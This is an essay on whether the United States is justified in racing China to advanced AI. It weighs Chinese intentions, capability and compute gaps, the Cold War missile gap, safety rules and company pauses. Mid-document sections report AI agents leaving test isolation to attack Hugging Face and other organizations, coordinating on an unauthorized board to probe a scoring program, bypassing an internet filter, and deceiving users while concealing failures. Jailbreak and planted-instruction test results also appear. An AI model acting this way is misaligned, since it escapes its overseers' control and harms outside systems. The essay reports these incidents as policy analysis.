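Some evidence suggests that China is racing. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious and uncommitted, which is fair, but general AI is still part of a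 national plan.

Chinese companies are less cautious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. NBC News reported the following month that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some people in the United States were taking notice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba, alongside Meta, as an established company explicitly aiming for superintelligence.

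Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest a fraction of what Western ones do, contrasting the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. The choice of Zhipu favours Transformer's argument, because Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is far less than the hundreds of billions American companies are spending on data centres, but it is still substantial.

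These companies matter because China could reach AGI first without a state plan. The American laboratories got this far mostly as private businesses, and the CCP could take over a successful Chinese laboratory more easily than Washington could take over OpenAI. The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project therefore counts against the claim that the Chinese state is already racing to build AGI, but it doesn't rule out China getting there first.

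The Chinese state could be racing in secret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing deliberates behind closed doors, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and changes to its rules. A secret project wouldn't appear in a published plan, but it would need enormous data centres and a large share of the country's advanced chips, which are harder to hide than a policy. The fact that nobody has seen China pool its chips is therefore better evidence against this than the missing word in the AI+ Initiative.

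Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between the two countries and that many leading models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They think neither would be likely in a real race. The point about open models is weak, since a company that is behind has good reason to give its models away to win users from the leader.

China's official language has stayed cautious. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold regular talks, which Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

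Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh. He describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physics. Part of the disagreement is about the word "race". Ferguson may well be right that the two countries are competing hard and without rules, and Ó hÉigeartaigh may still be right that only one of them has many powerful people who think the contest ends with superintelligence. On the public evidence, China wants to be a leader in AI and some of its companies want superintelligence, but there is little sign that the Party has made reaching it first a national aim. That could change within months, and outsiders might not learn of it immediately.

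### Who profits from the story of a race

American companies have commercial reasons to say that China is racing. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

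Other companies have used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website that opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, on the ground that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data, though copyright law seems unlikely to decide whether the CCP dominates the world.

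People who warn about China's AI progress can also gain from military contracts and investments. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would all gain from the build-out he recommended. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

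People who profit from warning of a race to AGI can still be right, and some companies profit from denying there is one. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The companies did not invent the story alone. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes it largely to officials and policy pundits who see AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. Transformer also traces the Biden administration's policy to people who were sincerely worried about AGI, several of them at organisations funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had no obvious motive to say this. Commercial interest seems to explain how widely the story has spread, and the unrelated requests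 that companies attach to it, better than it explains why people first believed it.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models are close behind American ones on most public tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the best open models about four months behind the frontier. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so this estimate is a guide to China's position, but only a rough one because companies in both countries may keep their best systems private. It also doesn't show how much Chinese laboratories discovered themselves and how much they copied by training on the outputs of American models.

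In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Cyber skill bears more directly on military power than a general score does. But a model that can hack a practice target may not be able to break into a well-defended military network, and we can infer little about submarines or missiles from these tests.

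Single releases attract more attention than these estimates. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also became a national security story when it appeared in July 2026. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast with the two companies' heads of national security policy, listed it among recent headlines in its introduction. But a striking release shows only what one company can do at one moment. By September, Xiaomi claimed that its new model had overtaken Kimi K3 on a widely used combined benchmark, scoring 46 to Kimi's 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces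 Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The best American models had scored 53 on the same benchmark earlier that month.

The gap in computing power is much wider. By Alexander's estimate, the United States has about ten times as much as China. Computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many copies of a finished model it can use. If five American companies shared the American total equally, a Chinese project that pooled every chip in the country would still have half as much as each of them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, points to China's advantages in energy supply and in putting AI to use quickly. National totals also don't show how efficiently anyone uses the chips.

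China is only a few months behind with a tenth of the computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, explain this by saying that each further advance at the frontier costs more than the last, while a follower can learn from existing models. If this is right, a four-month gap is weak evidence that China could be first. A laboratory that depends on copying can stay four months behind for years without being able to overtake, because once it draws level it has nobody ahead to copy.

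### The missile gap

The United States has badly overestimated a rival's strength before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviets to have up to 10 prototype missiles by mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

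In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four. The United States had several times as many.

Much of the error came from confusing what the Soviets could do with what they were doing. The 1958 estimate described how many missiles Soviet industry could produce. But the first Soviet missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, and the leadership chose to build very few and wait for a better one. Aschenbrenner similarly plans for an all-out Chinese effort without knowing whether there will be one.

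Several people and groups gained from the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted to look strong, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, insisted on the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviets had only a few missiles. Kennedy gained an election issue, and the manufacturers gained orders. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he wouldn't reveal the flights to prove his case. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, long after it turned out to be ahead of the Soviets. Rendall and colleagues think today's technology lobby resembles earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated foreign threats.

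Americans know more about Chinese AI than they did about Soviet missiles, because anyone can download a Chinese open model and test it. They are therefore less likely to be badly wrong about China's current capability. But they could still repeat the other mistake of 1958, which was to assume that the Soviets planned to build all the missiles they were able to build.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still thought that the Soviet Union would most probably get its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. In the 1960s, after the embarrassment of the missile gap, American forecasts repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would have. The missile gap suggests that a claim about China needs more checking when the people making it hold the secret evidence and will receive the money, but it doesn't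 justify assuming that China is weaker or less ambitious than it looks.

### What a short lead would be worth

Building advanced AI first might not let China dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think proponents of racing imagine a threshold, a level of AI that lets its owner defeat anyone who hasn't reached it. But progress may be more gradual, in which case dominance would depend on the size of the lead. A country with the 30th generation of AI might easily defeat one with the 15th but not one with the 29th. The measured leads are a matter of months.

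In Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example, the winning side was 20 to 30 years ahead. If AI sped up research tenfold, which is roughly what he expects, a four-month lead would equal a little over three years of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead about six. For a four-month lead to equal 20 years, AI would have to speed up research sixtyfold.

To dominate militarily, a country would also have to turn its inventions into weapons. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded in 2023 that a country was rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that, on this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been slow, so AI might not be able to manufacture them quickly. In the Council on Foreign Relations'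 *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technologist Alvin Wang Graylin makes the related point that breakthroughs require experiments, which take time. He says a mind with an IQ of a million would have a very limited view of the world if it were stuck in a room with only game shows to watch.

This argument is less reassuring about China than about most countries, because China is the world's largest manufacturer. If dominance depends on mass-producing drones, a lead in AI would be more dangerous if China held it than if the United States did.

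A country that falls behind can also steal its rival's models. Security experts rate AI companies on a five-level scale, and a company at the top level can hold off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most companies are thought to be at level two or three, and that a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise them to level four or five. They conclude that competitors may always be able to catch up by stealing a finished model. Most of this evidence concerns theft from American companies, but the lesser-evil argument depends on whether American spies could steal from a Chinese one, which is harder to judge from outside. If they succeeded, the United States would have far more chips than China to run the stolen model.

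The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. A Lowy Institute article argues that if American laboratories achieve superintelligence, Chinese ones will probably follow closely, just as the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. A speaker on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast says that even a temporary monopoly can be terrible, because the only time anyone dropped atomic bombs was when one country had them. During its four-year monopoly, the United States destroyed two Japanese cities but didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. If AI works the same way, a Chinese lead could be disastrous for Taiwan without letting the Communist Party dominate the world.

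If theft failed, the country that was behind could sabotage its rival's data centres with malicious software or, in desperation, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state that expected to be dominated would have very strong incentives to do this, and that a laboratory could not currently prevent a determined attack. The threat of sabotage makes domination less likely but increases the risk of war.

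Nuclear weapons are probably the largest obstacle to Chinese dominance. To dominate the United States by force, China would have to prevent it from retaliating, and even a few surviving weapons would do enormous harm. The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, each able to carry about 20 missiles, and each missile can carry several warheads. If only 80 warheads survived a surprise attack and a Chinese defence stopped 95% of them, four would still reach their targets. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon considered how AI might overcome a nuclear deterrent, such as by locating submarines or building a leak-proof missile defence. He argued that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

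Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, we can't conceive of. Rendall and colleagues read this as an argument for discounting the threat, and they object that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They cite a comparison to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is a fair warning against certainty, but we can't infer from it how likely a Chinese superintelligence would be to succeed. It applies equally to countermeasures, since the United States would have its own advanced AI to help hide its submarines.

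### If AI improves itself

The best reply to this is that an intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a very long one. According to people who expect this, as Amadori and colleagues describe their reasoning, human researchers would no longer limit the pace of progress, and AI could relieve shortages by designing more efficient chips and speeding up their production. The gap between the leader and the rest would then keep growing, so no one could catch up with whoever crossed this point first, even if the initial lead was small. A country that started four months behind might have something like generation 15 of its AI when the leader has generation 30.

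Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, calls it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leader to hold its advantage indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global one. He disputes the claim that China is racing for such an advantage, so his work gives no reason to think that losing such a race would be harmless.

One early prediction of this kind looks doubtful. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. With 2026 nearly over, the measured gaps are still only months. But the prediction was about later years, and AI has not yet fully taken over AI research, so the theory has not been properly tested.

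Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer differently, arguing that nobody can dominate the world with AI they don't control, and that an intelligence explosion would make control harder to keep because development would be so fast. So the more strongly someone believes in an explosion, the less sure they should be that it would let any government dominate.

This is a powerful objection to a democracy that hopes to dominate others, but it has less force against one that fears being dominated. Suppose China would have a 50% chance of turning an intelligence explosion into world domination if it kept control of its AI. A 30% chance of losing control would lower the overall chance of Chinese domination to 35%, but it would also add a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would kill or disempower everyone, so it is hardly a reason to worry less about China going first. An American project would face the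 same danger, and the argument for racing then depends on which country would be more careful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also show how doubts about domination affect a country's incentives. On the racing view, they give a country a payoff of 4 for racing while its rival holds back, and 3 if both hold back. Because a decisive advantage is uncertain, they lower the 4 to a 3, which removes the temptation to race when the rival holds back. They warn readers not to take the numbers seriously beyond their order, but here the order depends on how far they lower the payoff. If racing alone were worth even slightly more than both holding back, the temptation would remain.

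In the earlier illustration, racing was justified only if a Chinese victory had a nearly 30% chance of ending in permanent world rule. That outcome would take four steps. First, AI progress would have to accelerate enough to make a short lead very large. Second, China would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and other countries would have to fail to catch up through theft or sabotage. Third, the Party would have to try to rule the world, and fourth, it would have to make its rule permanent. If these steps were independent, each would need a probability of about 74% to give 30% overall. They aren't independent, because a fast enough intelligence explosion would leave little time for theft and might produce weapons that nobody can foresee. Someone who confidently expects such an explosion can easily reach 30%, but even 10% seems high to someone who expects AI to advance as other technologies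 have.

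## Would the rival be less careful?

Either China or the United States might lose control of advanced AI if it built it first. Proponents of racing assume that American developers would handle this danger at least as well as Chinese ones. A small difference in care changes the case for racing little, but a very large one could decide whether racing is justified. The first comparison between racing and holding back assumed that the rival's chance of catastrophe was 10 percentage points higher than the democracy's. With those invented numbers, racing was justified if T, the badness of rival control, was above about 0.27. If both sides are equally careful, the threshold rises to 0.34. If the rival's risk is 30 points higher, the threshold falls to 0.05, and racing is justified even for someone who expects the CCP to govern fairly well.

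### What each government requires

China's binding AI rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The rules generally don't require developers to assess what their most capable models could do or to publish the results.

Chinese officials know about the danger. A national standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China wrote the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose latest version lists the risks that a model will acquire permissions or outside resources without authorization, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or get round its safeguards. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the committee also warns about agents that can use networks, run programs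 and handle files. If developers monitor or isolate such agents badly, the agents may act on real systems outside their intended limits. American agents did almost exactly this in July 2026. But SemiAnalysis points out that the framework creates no mandatory duties for developers of more capable models.

In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating on AI. According to Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave. The companies must also test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, for example by attacking critical infrastructure or creating biological weapons, and tell the government if it could. They may not retaliate against employees who report violations. New York's law takes effect only in January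 2027 (Mondaq 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). These laws address catastrophic risk more directly than China's do, but they mainly require companies to write policies and disclose results.

US federal policy is looser. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must keep its lead (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Commerce Department did order Anthropic to suspend a new model in June 2026, days after its release, but it did so through an export-control directive and cited national security.

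On paper, then, American developers face somewhat stronger rules about the most dangerous models. It is hard to say how long this will last. If the CCP came to fear losing control of AI, it could probably impose strict rules on its companies faster than Congress could. It could also exempt a project it considered vital.

### What companies publish, and how experts grade them

SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It looked for published safety results for each model, such as how often it produced harmful output or how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass its safeguards) worked. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by launch day.

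These figures may make Chinese companies look worse than they are. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to other sizes and versions of that model, so a company that published tests of one model and released five smaller variants would get credit for one in six. Companies may also test in private. DeepSeek, for instance, says it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages and calculated no figure for American companies.

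It also found, more tellingly, that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model along with published tests of its dangerous capabilities in all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies from both countries on the same measures. The institute, whose president is Tegmark, asked seven experts to assess nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who founded an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts graded each company against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A). These are the results for the eight American and Chinese companies.

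| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |

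The American companies averaged 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, roughly a C- and a D-. But xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, so how careful an American winner would be depends on which company wins.

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, as one would expect if Chinese law concentrates on users. The existential safety grade matters most here, because it covers each company's strategy for catastrophic risks and its research on controlling AI. No company in either country got more than a D+ on it. The panel criticized the Chinese companies for publishing no safety framework and for deferring to the government, a strategy for highly advanced AI that it called "complete passivity". It considered even the industry's best efforts "entirely inadequate".

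Companies score higher on the index for being open as well as for being careful. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Z.ai and the four highest-scoring American companies answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely any one model performs. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the worst incidents of the summer.

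The US government has tested some Chinese models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their task. These differences are large, but the models are now old, and the agency belongs to one of the competitors. The tests also measured how easily people can misuse a model, which is weak evidence of whether it would escape its developers' control.

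ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that Chinese laboratories also tend to rush models out, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable ones in-house for months. The delay gives the American companies more time for testing, but they could still lose control of a model before releasing it.

### When American agents broke into other people's systems

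Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out while taking a test of their hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated about 1,200 agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked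 computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Anthropic then reported that three of its own models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal.

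These incidents are strong evidence that leading American companies did not contain their agents properly. They failed at fairly basic tasks, such as keeping a test separate from the internet and noticing when an agent left the test. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Anyone who assumed that American companies had the danger under control should raise their estimate of d, the chance of catastrophe if the democracy is first.

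They are much weaker evidence about which country is more careful. No comparable Chinese break-in has become public, but that may be because Chinese agents are less capable (the best Chinese models are months behind), because Chinese companies isolate their agents better, or because nobody reported the incidents. The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that, in tests, Chinese agents could deceive users, evade restrictions and conceal their failures, so the underlying problem is probably the same in both countries.

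American openness about failures helps reduce the danger because other developers can learn from them, but it also makes American companies look worse than competitors that disclose nothing. China's laboratories have mostly trailed the American ones and have not yet had to manage the world's most capable model, so how they would behave if they did is largely a guess.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the leading American companies are more careful than their Chinese rivals, mainly in testing and disclosure, but it doesn't support a gap of 30 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. On existential safety, the best American companies and the worst Chinese one all received grades between F and D+, and nobody knows how to turn such grades into probabilities.

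### Using a lead to buy time

A better argument for racing than comparing grades is that a long lead would let the democracy slow down at the most dangerous moment. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to use part of its lead this way, for example by doing extra work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) while AI is rapidly improving itself.

Using the lead to work on safety could greatly strengthen the case for racing. In the first comparison, racing raised the democracy's own chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Suppose the democracy gets ahead and then spends enough of its lead on safety to reduce the 20% to 15%. The threshold for T then falls from 0.27 to about 0.12. If it reduces the risk to 10%, racing makes catastrophe slightly less likely than holding back does, because racing also stops the less careful side from going first. Racing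 would then be better no matter how mild the rival's rule might be.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that AI development should slow down now. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, so researchers could use the time well. He believes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

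He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check how it trains its models and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the plan.

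China's progress limits the second step. Amodei writes that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible through measures such as export controls. Some critics think any slowdown is a mistake. Leavy (2026) takes Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

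In November, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he wants an extra year or two, giving up the whole lead would provide a year at most. Any more time would have to come from a wider lead or from China slowing down as well.

The limit may be less strict than it looks, because Chinese laboratories progress faster by learning from American models. ChinaTalk puts China about seven months behind, judging by release dates. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. China closes about half of that gap through distillation, which means training its models on the outputs of American ones. If American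 laboratories held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap might hardly change.

By the same estimate, a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting computing power would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

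Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is similarly optimistic. He puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. He acknowledges that this could go wrong if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls fail.

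These are reasonable arguments, but the evidence about distillation is scarce and shows how China has behaved as a follower. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that it has cut the data copiers take from its models by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways round its defences. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, leaving more room to slow down. If they fail, slowing down should reduce the lead by less than Amodei's rule implies, because China would still depend on American progress.

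### What safety rules cost

Alexander asks a narrower question, whether the safety laws that people have actually proposed would lose the race. He starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, which two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run while spending perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work, about a thousandth of his figure of $25 billion or more for training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay matter more, and suggested that the tests would add 1% to the cost in total. He adds another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

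If the United States could otherwise train a model 10 times as large as China's best, a 2% increase in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Alexander considers a tenfold advantage in computing power worth one to two years. At that rate, the 2% increase would shorten the US lead by three to six days. If he has underestimated the cost and it is really 10%, the lead would shrink by two to four weeks.

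Selling chips to China could reduce the American advantage far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites a calculation that one proposed change to the export rules would shrink that advantage from 10–30 times to about twice. He notes that some who warn most loudly that safety rules will help China also support such sales.

He also thinks safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models against theft, and good security keeps out Chinese spies as well as stopping AI systems from escaping. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. If rules prevent a small disaster, they may also prevent the panicked, much harsher regulation that would follow it.

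Alexander's estimate that modest safety rules would cause a delay of days is a good answer to anyone who opposes them because of China. But the delay is that short partly because the rules require so little. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models when their agents broke into other people's systems. If making advanced AI safe takes the extra year or two that Amodei wants, Alexander's estimate doesn't cover that delay.

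### Whether leaders spend their leads

A lead in AI makes a country safer only if someone gives up part of it by slowing down. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which is how one would expect competition to reduce caution.

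In the months after the attack on Hugging Face, however, companies did pause. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training for two weeks. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and six days later began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. It limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

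The August pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use that gave its most capable models access to tools (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it would judge that itself. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

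Anthropic's next delay was less of an emergency measure. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to add more than 100 others. This is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

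But Anthropic was giving up its own lead, and other American companies could keep going. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google passes Anthropic while it waits, the United States stays just as far ahead of China, but the leading model comes from a company that has not slowed down. A country can give up some of its lead only if all its leading companies slow down together, which is why Amodei's second step needs the government.

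In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation. He still opposes stopping AI development, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes that a new model much more capable than earlier ones should not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

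The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that AI will need about six more generations once it starts to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, at least as long as Amodei's estimate of the whole American lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research while the newest model was held back.

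Some critics doubt that extra time would be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). If developers have no method that would work even when applied carefully, six weeks of careful work won't reduce d by much. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would rather ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

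The people who want a larger lead may also never feel able to use it to slow down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). If the United States can't give up even a month, it can't use its lead to take more care over safety. Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, that they would be more comfortable slowing down once the United States was further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

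## If each side races because the other does, is either justified?

China's leaders could also conclude that they must build advanced AI first because the other side would misuse it. The symmetry objection to the lesser-evil argument starts from this possibility.

1. If the fear that a worse government will build advanced AI first justifies one state in racing, it justifies any other state that has the same fear on similar grounds.
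2. The United States and China each have grounds for this fear.
3. So the fear justifies both of them in racing, or neither.
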